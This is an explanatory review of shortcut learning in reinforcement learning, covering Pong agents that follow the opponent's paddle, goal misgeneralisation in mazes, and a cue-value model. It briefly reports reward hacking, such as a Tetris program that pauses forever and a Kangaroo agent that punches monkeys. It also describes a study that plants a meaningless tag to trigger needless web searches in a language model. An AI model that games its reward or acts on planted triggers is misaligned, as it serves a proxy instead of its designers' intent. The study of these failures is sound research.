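# Shortcut learning in deep and symbolic reinforcement learning agents

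## Background: learning agents, symbolic policies and shortcuts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a score, called the reward, and a learning rule makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A cue is any feature of the observation that the agent can base its action on. Because the reward doesn't depend on why an action was right, the agent can learn a shortcut, which is a decision rule that earns reward in training by using a cue that is correlated with the right action but isn't what makes it right.

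*Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) gives an example from a small board game. A neural network steered a plus sign around a board, earning a point for touching a cross and losing one for touching a circle. In one version, the crosses and circles were always in the same places. After a few hundred rounds of training, the network collected only crosses. It had learned to move diagonally down the board, a route that meets only crosses in that layout. The right move in this game depends on the shape of the object ahead, but on a fixed board an object's position predicts its shape, so a rule that ignores shape can do just as well. When the researchers scattered the objects at random, only about half of those the network collected were crosses, no better than chance.

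"Go for crosses" and "follow the diagonal" both score well on the fixed board, so researchers can't tell from that score which one an agent has learned. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) formalize the general point in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Training selects one function from a large family by its score on the training data, but two functions that both score well there can disagree elsewhere. Which one training selects depends on the biases built into the model and on accidents such as the random starting weights. Testing in the training environment never reveals the disagreement, yet researchers have traditionally run game benchmarks this way, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) complain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*.

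The term "shortcut learning" became common through work on neural networks in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) used it to group failures that researchers had been describing separately, for instance as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. One example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. The paper also describes a toy experiment in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules therefore give the right answer, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or position. New pictures generated in the same way cannot show which rule the network uses. Moving the shapes reduced the network's accuracy to chance, which showed that it had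 been relying on position.

A shortcut can also go unnoticed because it barely affects accuracy. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions using a web search and a Python interpreter. In one training run, they put a meaningless tag, styled like a web-index reference, in front of every factual question and left the mathematics questions unchanged. They then added the tag to school mathematics problems, where a search does not help. The model searched on 40.1% of problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it, but its accuracy was similar, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. Yang and colleagues therefore define the shortcut by tool choice rather than accuracy. It occurs when a cue sharply raises the probability that the model chooses a tool, though the tool brings no advantage on the problem at hand.

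### How the agents learn

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new observation. It picks actions using a policy, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as a mapping from states to actions. The agent aims to maximize its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1.

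*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied this scheme to the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard collection of Atari 2600 games for training and testing agents. An action is a joystick move, the observation is the screen, and the reward is the change in the game score. A single screen does not show the full state, such as which way a ball is moving, so the network received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The reward for a good move may arrive thousands of steps later, after much else has happened on the screen, so the agent can easily credit the wrong cue.

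The learning algorithm is the rule that adjusts the policy based on experience. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) sorts these algorithms into two overlapping families: value-based methods, which learn to predict how good each action is, and policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly.

The value-based method that Mnih and colleagues introduced is the Deep Q-Network, or DQN. Its network takes in the four frames and puts out one number for each action, Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest number, apart from a share of random moves that keep it exploring. Training rests on the Bellman equation:

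Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the state s′ that follows. The algorithm computes this sum from its current estimates and adjusts Q(s, a) towards it. It trains on moves drawn at random from a store of past play, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from efficiently. DQN used the same network design and settings for all seven games, and it beat earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. Each game still needed its own training run, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

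Three descendants of DQN change what the network learns to predict:

- C51 predicts a whole distribution of returns where DQN predicts the average. *Plasticine* (2025) describes it as assigning a probability to each of a fixed row of possible returns.
- Munchausen DQN adds a term to the reward, the scaled logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the action taken. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) writes this term as ατ ln π(a|s). According to the derivation in *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it implicitly holds each new policy close to the previous one.
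- i-DQN, which Vincent, Palenicek and colleagues (2024), in *Iterated Q-Network*, proposed, learns a sequence of value functions, so that several consecutive Bellman updates go on at once.

A policy-gradient method uses a network that outputs a probability for each action, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return. Many such methods also learn a value function to help with this, which is why the families overlap. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far the policy can move in one update. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let A be the advantage, meaning how much better the action did than expected. The objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) is the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, averaged over experience. If ε is 0.2, for example, making a good action more than 20% more likely doesn't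 raise the objective any further. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues) describes a system that separates acting from learning: many copies of the agent play while a central learner updates the policy. The copies' policies lag slightly behind the learner's, so a correction called V-trace reweights their experience.

None of these algorithms favours the intended rule over a shortcut. If two rules produce the same actions throughout training, they earn the same rewards. Every quantity the algorithms compute from rewards and action probabilities, such as a Bellman target, a return distribution or an advantage, is then the same for both. An algorithm could still, as a side effect, influence which rule the agent learns, for instance through how much it explores or how its updates interact with the network.

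### Deep and symbolic agents

Researchers commonly contrast "deep" agents with "symbolic" ones, which conflates the type of input an agent receives with the form of its policy. Pixel agents receive screen images, while object-centric agents receive a list or map of objects with properties such as position, size and colour. The policy may be a neural network, whose workings are hard to interpret, or a symbolic policy, written as a decision tree, logical rules or a program.

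The SCoBots in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) are an example of agents with a symbolic policy. The agent gets a list of objects, computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and uses a decision tree to select an action. In the game *Skiing*, one branch of the tree steers right when the horizontal distance from the player to the left flag exceeds 15 pixels. PPO first trains a small neural network on the object data, and a separate procedure then distils that network into the tree, so the tree itself does not learn from reward. Delfosse and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the network, which makes it an object-centric agent with a neural policy.

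Blüml and colleagues list further types in their survey of earlier work, including the logical rules of Jiang and Luo (2019) and the programs of Kohler and colleagues (2024). The grid below shows one example in each cell, where one exists.

| Form of the policy | Agent reads pixels | Agent reads objects |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | DQN, by Mnih and colleagues | Network version of SCoBots, by Delfosse and colleagues |
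| Decision tree | No example in the survey by Blüml and colleagues | SCoBots, by Delfosse and colleagues |
| Logical rules | No example in the same survey | Jiang and Luo |
| Program | No example in the same survey | Kohler and colleagues |

The gaps are expected, because a rule or a branch of a tree needs something nameable to test, like a distance or a colour, and a single pixel seldom means anything alone. But they make "deep versus symbolic" an awkward comparison, since going from DQN to a decision tree changes both the input and the policy. We can tell which change mattered only by also testing the object-reading network in the top right cell. Researchers also use the terms loosely. Blüml and colleagues write of "symbolic/object-centric agents" as one group, although two of the three kinds they tested have neural networks for policies. One of these takes object data as input, and the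 other takes an image with the background masked out. The third kind, SCoBots, uses trees.

Researchers hoped that symbols would help learning agents before there was evidence on shortcuts. In 2016, Garnelo and colleagues argued that deep agents learn slowly, cannot plan, are opaque, and often do very badly on a new task that closely resembles the old one. They pointed out that a human beginner soon notices that Pong and Breakout both have a paddle and a ball, while a network trained on pixels has no such description to work with. They proposed using a neural network to turn the image into symbols and a symbolic component to choose the actions.

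Their prototype played the game of crosses and circles. A small network, trained beforehand on 5,000 random images, picked out the objects and sorted them by type. The system then recorded the relative positions of nearby objects and learned a separate table of action values for each pair of object types. To choose a move, it added the values from all the tables that applied. On the fixed board, about 70% of the objects it collected were crosses, compared with 100% for DQN. When trained only on the fixed board and tested on random ones, it again reached about 70%, while DQN stayed at chance.

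This result is weaker evidence for symbolic policies than it appears. DQN also stayed near 50% when Garnelo and colleagues trained it on random boards from the start, at least within the 1,000 rounds they allowed, so the diagonal route cannot fully explain its failure to transfer. The prototype also received only relative positions, so it could not easily have learned to follow the diagonal from the starting square. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about their stars and moons. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken the position shortcut that their fully connected network took. (DQN has convolutional layers too, but they feed into a fully connected one, where position is available again.) The prototype may have avoided the shortcut because its designers left out the cues for it, with the symbolic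 form of the policy contributing little.

### Problems easily mistaken for shortcuts

Calling a behaviour a shortcut assumes that the reward was correctly specified. When the reward is badly specified, the behaviour that earns the most reward is not what the designers wanted, even in training. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and the Atari game *Kangaroo* gives more points for punching monkeys than for rescuing the joey. They count such reward hacking as shortcut learning too, but it seems better to separate the two because the remedies differ. More varied training can expose a misleading cue, but it doesn't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour in every variation. Both faults can occur in one agent, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes of misspecified and misgeneralised goals.

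Goal misgeneralisation is closer to a shortcut, and the two overlap. It occurs when an agent outside training competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. For example, an agent that always found its coin at the end of a level in training runs to the end and ignores a coin placed elsewhere. Shah and colleagues give another example, in which the reward function is correct throughout. An agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the outset. In training it shares the world with an expert partner that takes the right order, and it learns to follow. When the researchers substituted a partner that always takes a wrong order, the agent kept following, steering skilfully around obstacles and collecting repeated penalties, although it could observe its past reward.

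Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new environments, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They formally define goal misgeneralisation as low reward in the new environment together with behaviour that is more probable under a model of goal-directed agents than under a model of unoptimised policies. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, because otherwise it fails from a lack of ability.

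An agent can behave consistently even when its training objective doesn't specify what it should do. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a single object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then put them in mazes with two objects. Training had not specified which object to prefer. Brown and Young then fitted a score for each object, separately for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs held out from the fitting.

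Delfosse and colleagues treat goal misalignment in reinforcement learning as an instance of shortcut learning. This fits the agent that follows its partner, because it uses the partner's path as a cue and staying with the partner becomes its goal. It fits other cases less well, because a shortcut concerns what a decision depends on, whereas goal misgeneralisation concerns where competent behaviour leads. The language models that made needless searches took a shortcut but still answered correctly, so they had no wrong goal. A Pong player that has learned to watch the opponent's paddle may flounder when it can no longer see the paddle, rather than competently pursue a wrong goal.

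An agent can also flounder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The input was unlike anything in training, but every cue kept its relation to the right action. Judged by score alone, this failure would even look milder than following the wrong partner, which earns a large negative total in that environment, while idle or random play usually earns 0 or 1. A drop in score after a change to the environment is therefore not enough to show that the agent relied on a shortcut. To show that, an experimenter has to break the link between the suspected cue and the right action while leaving the intended rule as usable as before.

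## The Pong agent that watches its opponent

The best-documented attempt to break such a link comes from the Atari game Pong. Two paddles on opposite sides of the screen move only up and down. The agent controls one, and the game's program controls the other. The agent gains a point when its opponent misses the ball and loses a point when the agent misses. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so the agent's total score lies between −21 and 21 (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026).

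To return the ball, the agent must move its paddle to where the ball will arrive. It doesn't need the opponent's position for this, only for aiming the ball past the opponent. But the opponent's position is a very good guide to where the ball is. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, by Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, the game moves the opponent up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the opponent follows the ball with a small delay.

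Delfosse and colleagues, who built the SCoBots, measured how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball. They had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the vertical positions of the paddle and ball every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the two positions, was 0.996. Two rank correlations, which compare only orderings, were 0.995 (Spearman) and 0.964 (Kendall). A skilled agent's games would probably give lower correlations, because it scores by sending the ball where the opponent can't reach it. But the ball is then moving away from the agent, whereas a ball moving toward the agent has just been hit by the opponent, so it starts out level with the opponent's paddle.

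The ball also flickers, so it is missing from some frames, while the opponent's paddle stays visible. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that this made the paddle the more reliable cue for the SCoBots. But the SCoBots' object lists came from the console's memory, so a ball missing from the picture may still have been in the list. For pixel agents, the usual preprocessing removes much of the flicker. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), who reimplemented the Atari games for graphics processors in *JAXtari*, describe this step as taking the maximum of each pixel over the last two frames, which restores a ball missing from only one of them. Flicker may still contribute, but the shortcut doesn't need it, because the reward hardly distinguishes the two cues even when the ball is always visible.

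### Why the reward does not rule out the shortcut

Let b be the ball's vertical position, e the opponent's, and δ = e − b the lag between them. A ball-tracker moves its paddle towards b, and an opponent-tracker moves its paddle towards e. Neither should aim to hit the ball with the centre of its paddle. Delfosse and colleagues explain in the SCoBots paper that the opponent easily catches a flat shot, and that the agent gets a steep one only by hitting the ball with the outer three pixels of its paddle. Both policies can allow for this by adding the same few pixels to their target.

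Write J for a policy's expected return. A standard identity in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, gives the gap between the two:

J(ball-tracker) − J(opponent-tracker) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

The average is over games that the opponent-tracker plays. V(s) is the return that the ball-tracker would get from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the return it would get if it first made the opponent-tracker's move a. Each term is therefore the return lost by departing once from the ball-tracker's play.

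Nearly all of these terms are zero or close to it. Both policies make the same move much of the time, and when they differ, the opponent-tracker is typically a little late but still reaches the ball. The difference hurts performance only when the lag makes the paddle miss or spoils the angle of the shot.

As an invented example, if the lag makes the opponent-tracker miss one extra ball in 500, and 100 balls come towards it in a game, it loses about 0.2 extra points per game. Scores vary far more than that for other reasons. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 16.0 for PPO agents on Pong, with a spread of 3.4. Early in training, the agent has even less evidence to learn from because points are rare. In the SCoBots experiments, an agent acting at random needed about 2,230 steps on average to win a point.

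An agent could also aim at a weighted average of the two cues, wb + (1 − w)e, which equals b + (1 − w)δ. For any weight w from 0 to 1, that target is no further from the ball than the opponent is. Training therefore rewards a continuous range of policies almost equally, from watching only the ball to watching only the opponent.

The next example uses invented positions and assumes that the agent's paddle is fast enough to reach its target. The ball moves down by four pixels per frame and reaches the agent in frame 6, and the opponent follows the ball one frame behind. The ball is missing from frames 2 and 6, so in those frames the ball-tracker aims at the ball's last visible position. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, as in the real game, so the agent returns the ball if the paddle's centre is within 8 pixels of it.

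| Frame | Ball's true position | Ball on screen | Opponent | Ball-tracker's target | Opponent-tracker's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 96 |
| 2 | 104 | missing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 108 | 108 | 104 | 108 | 104 |
| 4 | 112 | 112 | 108 | 112 | 108 |
| 5 | 116 | 116 | 112 | 116 | 112 |
| 6 | 120 | missing | 116 | 116 | 116 |

In frame 6 both policies aim at 116, four pixels from the ball. Both return it and earn the same reward. The ball-tracker's target was closer to the ball in four of the six frames, but the reward doesn't depend on that.

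If the ball were missing from frames 4 and 5 as well, the ball-tracker would aim at 108, 12 pixels off, and lose the point, while the opponent-tracker would still return the ball. That is a long gap, and a better ball-tracker would extrapolate from the ball's speed. Still, the shortcut can score higher than the intended rule if the ball is hard enough to see.

### The tests with a hidden and a frozen opponent

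Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut when they read the decision tree of a SCoBot trained on Pong. In the state they examined, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To check this, they tested agents on two versions of the game. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, which they call *LazyEnemy*, the opponent freezes after returning the ball until the agent hits it back.

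Every agent trained only on normal Pong, using PPO for 20 million frames with three random seeds. The best-scoring checkpoint from each seed was then tested in 20 games. On normal Pong, the pixel agents averaged 16.4 points and the unguided SCoBots, whose inputs no person had pruned, averaged 17.2. Random play averaged −20.7. With the opponent invisible, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. Pixel agents trained with DQN showed similar drops.

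Delfosse and colleagues plot the scores on the two variations but don't give the numbers. The HackAtari paper, which shares two authors with the SCoBots paper, reports that the agents could no longer catch the ball in either test.

HackAtari is also the tool that produces the variations. The Atari games come without readable source code, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. Memory cells 21 and 50 hold the opponent's position. Overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game restores its value at the next step, so HackAtari writes to cell 21. At each step, it compares the ball's current and previous positions to determine its direction. If the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari writes back the position the opponent had when it hit the ball. Otherwise, it doesn't change the opponent's position.

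Freezing the opponent doesn't affect the ball's flight towards the agent, so tracking the ball should work as well as before. The game may even become easier, because a normal opponent follows the ball and is roughly level with it when the agent hits it, whereas a frozen one has to start chasing the shot from wherever it stopped.

The HackAtari paper reports scores for this version, again averaged over three seeds. Pixel agents trained with PPO on normal Pong, this time for 10 million frames, scored 16.0 on the normal game and −12.6 on the frozen one. Agents trained on the frozen version scored 18.1 on it, so it is no harder to learn. People scored −13.7 on the normal game and −12.2 on the frozen one, a difference well within the spread of their scores. But they were weak players, and the averages may come from as few as three of them.

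The PPO agents' score of −12.6 is a heavy defeat, but they still won about eight points per game. Random play on the frozen version wins about one point per game, for a score of −20.1.

### Could an unfamiliar screen explain the collapse?

The agents trained with both paddles visible, so one that tracks the ball well might still fail the hidden-opponent test because the screen looks unfamiliar. Hiding the opponent also makes the game harder in one respect, since the agent can't see where to aim. Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues caution that a drop in performance on a harder variation doesn't prove a shortcut.

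Hiding the opponent does not make Pong too difficult to play well. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs and trained them that way, the agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. They used steep shots that the opponent struggles to catch wherever it is. This doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as the reason agents trained with the opponent's position fail when it is hidden, though, because an agent that never receives that position gets the same input in both versions.

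The frozen-opponent test is better in this respect, because every object is still visible and looks normal. Only the combination of ball and opponent positions is new. Some novelty is unavoidable, because any test that breaks a correlation of 0.996 has to create combinations that were rare in training. But while the ball approaches, HackAtari changes only the opponent's position. If an agent now misses balls that it used to return, its moves must depend on that position somehow, apart from small effects of the opponent's later shots coming from different places.

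The SCoBots' decision tree shows that the distance to the opponent's paddle selects the move. Together with the collapse in performance, this is strong evidence of a shortcut. Pixel agents have no comparable tree to read. Importance maps for them highlighted the ball and both paddles, but Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) warn in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such evidence alone cannot establish whether a policy uses the features it attends to.

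Neuwirth and Riley (2021) encountered the Pong problem in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, three years before Delfosse and colleagues described it as previously unknown. They built their own version of Pong for an interactive exhibit and trained small networks to play it from the screen. After about 6,000 training iterations, the agents often beat an opponent that always tracked the ball, as the Atari one does. Neuwirth and Riley then introduced an opponent that tracked the ball only when the ball was approaching and otherwise moved up or down at random. The trained agents did no better against this opponent than random moves would, and they did equally badly against a person.

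In this test the opponent stayed on screen and kept moving, so the picture looked much as it had in training. The movement matters because the networks received the difference between successive frames, in which a stationary paddle disappears. Neuwirth and Riley concluded that the agents had probably used the opponent's paddle as an additional indicator of the ball's position.

Other results in the paper suggest why an agent might need a shortcut. Agents that trained against the partly random opponent from the start never scored more than 15 points in 10,000 iterations. An agent that trained with a ball 6 pixels wide instead of 2 outperformed all the others and could compete with a person. This fits the idea that agents had relied on the opponent's paddle because the network could hardly see the ball. The evidence is only suggestive, because the paper doesn't make clear which opponent this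 agent trained against.

Later results vary more than the collapse reported in 2024. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents for 40 million frames with three seeds. When the opponent was frozen, the score of their pixel agents fell from 21 to −4.38. An agent that received a list of object properties as input fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible score, and did almost as badly when the opponent was invisible. Pixel agents trained with C51 scored less than three points lower when the opponent was frozen, so not every pixel agent depends heavily on the opponent.

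In the same paper, Blüml and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on images with the background masked out, in four versions. All four kept a perfect score of 21 when the opponent became invisible, although they had trained with it in view. When the opponent was frozen, they averaged between 8.25 and 20.00. If an unfamiliar screen were the main problem, removing the paddle should have lowered scores more than leaving it in the wrong place. Instead, the misplaced paddle lowered them more, as one would expect if the networks rely partly on the paddle and can play without it, but are misled when it is in the wrong place. The averages are rough, since some of the confidence intervals span about 20 points. Blüml and colleagues also didn't test their ordinary pixel agents with the opponent invisible, so the same comparison isn't available for them.

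Partial reliance would also change how to interpret the original collapse. The HackAtari paper describes agents that learn to follow the enemy instead of the ball, which, for pixel agents, claims more than the scores show. If the opponent in the illustrative example is frozen at 96, the opponent-tracker aims 24 pixels away from the ball and misses. A policy that gives the ball and the opponent equal weight also misses, by 14 pixels, because it aims at 106, halfway between the opponent and the last sighting of the ball at 116. It would have returned that ball in normal Pong. A pixel agent could therefore lose most of its points to a frozen opponent while still making considerable use of the ball. Scores of −12.6 and −4.38, well above random play, would be consistent with that.

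Researchers do not yet know how much weight pixel agents give to each cue. They could find out by displacing the opponent a few pixels at a time and recording when the agent begins to miss. JAXtari makes such experiments easier because researchers can edit the game's rules directly in its code. It already includes a randomly moving Pong opponent as well as the frozen one.

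## What decides which cue an agent learns

In Pong, an agent can earn almost as much reward by watching the opponent as by watching the ball, so reward alone can't determine which of the two it learns to watch. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that could influence which cue is learned. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the right answer. Availability, or salience, is how easily a network can extract the cue from its input.

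Researchers built artificial classification data with two cues and set how often each cue was right and how salient it was. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more salient one. When the difference in salience was large enough, they over-relied on the more salient cue even if it was right less often than the other. Linear networks showed little of this bias, and deep networks showed more than shallow ones. In images, covering more pixels was enough to make a cue more salient.

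That would be consistent with the results in Pong, where the paddle is much larger than the ball and Neuwirth and Riley's agent did best with an enlarged ball. But Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled examples rather than reinforcement learning agents. The most detailed evidence on salience in reinforcement learning comes from mazes.

### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to rely more on colour than on shape.

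Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze to find out why. Most of their agents also chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that this is because of how screens encode colour. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the green numbers, but it then cannot tell a yellow line from a green one. Another agent may use the red numbers. On a plain black background, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line.

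These agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the mazes it saw. So chance can decide between equally good cues, and the cues need not match categories that people use. But the colour channel explains only part of the behaviour, since an agent's preference for green over red lines accounted for about half of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56).

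Brown and Young, whose agents chose consistently between objects never paired in training, found the opposite ranking of colour and shape. In their experiments, each episode takes place in a newly generated maze of 8 by 8 cells and lasts at most 200 steps. The agent sees a 128 by 128 pixel image. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 on each step that doesn't reach it. The goal is a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, for a total of 12 possible goals.

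Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps, using PPO and a convolutional network. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 more agents. They also trained agents with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on reward, for a total of 298 agents.

Brown and Young tested an agent by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one it reached first, if either, over 100 episodes. Adding a colour and two shapes gave 24 objects, or 276 pairs. The scores fitted to these tests predicted about 90% of held-out choices, excluding near-ties.

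On average, shape affected the agents' choices more than colour. The cross was the most salient cue, and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, was the least salient. But whether shape or colour mattered more depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

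Brown and Young relate the preference for shape to a known bias of convolutional networks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks and trained their agents with PPO. The two studies used different drawings and colours, and these differences may matter more than whether a cue counts as shape or colour. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found variation between seeds, so the averages over many agents are more trustworthy than comparisons between two.

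### What the agent learned earlier

Cues rewarded earlier in training can also keep influencing an agent after they stop earning rewards. One agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds afterwards, although neither cue had earned it a reward in the second stage. Averages over all the agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern.

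Previously learned cues also blocked the learning of new ones. When an agent trained on red diamonds was then trained on red crosses, its preference for red grew, but it came to value crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. In some runs of this kind, Brown and Young saw no drop in reward when the goal changed. The agent could already reach the red cross by heading for red, so it had little to gain from learning the new shape.

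The order of two goals matters when they share a cue. The cross shape often ended up with much less value if it appeared in the second goal than in the first. When the goals had nothing in common, reversing their order made no strong difference.

Brown and Young compare these effects to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning. In that model, an animal learns only to the extent that an outcome surprises it. If a light already predicts food, the animal learns almost nothing about a tone that later accompanies the light.

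### The latent policy gradient model

To predict such preferences from an agent's training history, Brown and Young replace the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, the latent variables w, and simulate how training would change these numbers. The method has four steps.

1. Each object gets a value. A list φ of ten zeros and ones marks the object's colour and shape, and its value is V = φ · Sw. S is a ten-by-ten matrix, the same for all agents, that sets how quickly each cue gains value and how far training on one cue affects another. The value of an object is simply the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.

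2. Values determine choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is exp(Vₐ) / (exp(Vₐ) + exp(V_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither. If only the goal g is there, the probability of reaching it is p = exp(V_g) / (1 + exp(V_g)).

3. Simulated training adjusts w by gradient ascent on the objective J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second term, the entropy, is largest when p is one half, so it holds the agent back from certainty. Its weight τ represents how imperfectly real agents pursue their goals. If there is a distractor, p also depends on the distractor's value.

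4. A second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced.

Without a distractor, the gradient is

∇J = (1 − τV_g) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ_g

It reaches zero when V_g = 1/τ, whichever cue supplied the value. Let K = SSᵀ, a table of similarities between cues. By the end of a stage, the value of any object or single cue i has changed by

ΔVᵢ = (1/τ − V_g) × K(i, g) / K(g, g)

V_g is the goal's value at the start of the stage. The bracket is the gap that training has to close, and the fraction is i's share of that gap. K(i, g) is the sum of i's similarities to the goal's colour and shape.

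In Brown and Young's fit, τ = 0.698, so an agent that trains on red crosses stops training when the goal's value reaches 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal. The fitted similarity is 4.52 between red and itself, 8.88 between cross and itself, and −0.41 between red and cross. Red's share of the gap is therefore (4.52 − 0.41) / (4.52 + 8.88 − 2 × 0.41), or about 33%, and the cross shape gets the other 67%. The fitted starting values are slightly negative because an untrained agent doesn't pursue anything. The same formula gives the values for an agent that trains on red diamonds first.

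| Training so far | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond | Value of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.27 | −0.65 | −1.38 |
| Red cross only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 | 1.43 |
| Red diamond only | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1.43 |

The agents in the second and fourth rows value red crosses equally, but the one in the second row relies on shape and the one in the fourth mostly on colour. The diamond keeps nearly all its value in the second stage, as it does in the real agents.

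Blocking has two causes here. Red already has value when the second stage begins, so the gap is 1.47 instead of 2.82, and the cross gains about half as much. This accounts for two thirds of the reduction in the cross's final value. The rest arises because the fitted similarities of crosses to diamonds and to red are both negative, so the first stage lowered the value of crosses.

Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value for w, a total of 57 numbers, to the choices of all 298 agents. They measured the error with the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes match the observed ones. They also fitted simpler versions, and tested whether a fit to agents with one stage of training could predict the choices of agents with two.

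| Version of the model | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No effects of one cue on another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full model predicts well for its size, given that even separate cue values fitted directly to each agent's choices leave an error of 0.125. Leaving the first stage out of the history makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order hardly changes them, at least when the model is fitted to all the agents. Order does have an effect when goals share a cue, but it explains little of the overall variation.

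A good fit doesn't show that the network contains ten such numbers. The model also assumes that the values of colour and shape can be added together. This suits objects with one colour and one shape, but may fail for cues that matter only in combination. Brown and Young tested only PPO, one network design and one kind of maze.

### Planted cues in tool-using language models

In the mazes, every cue of the goal object predicted reward perfectly. Yang and colleagues, who planted the tag that set off needless web searches, also varied how reliable a cue was. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, for 30 steps on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions and 500 mathematics problems from DeepMath. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A correct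 final answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of which tools the model had used.

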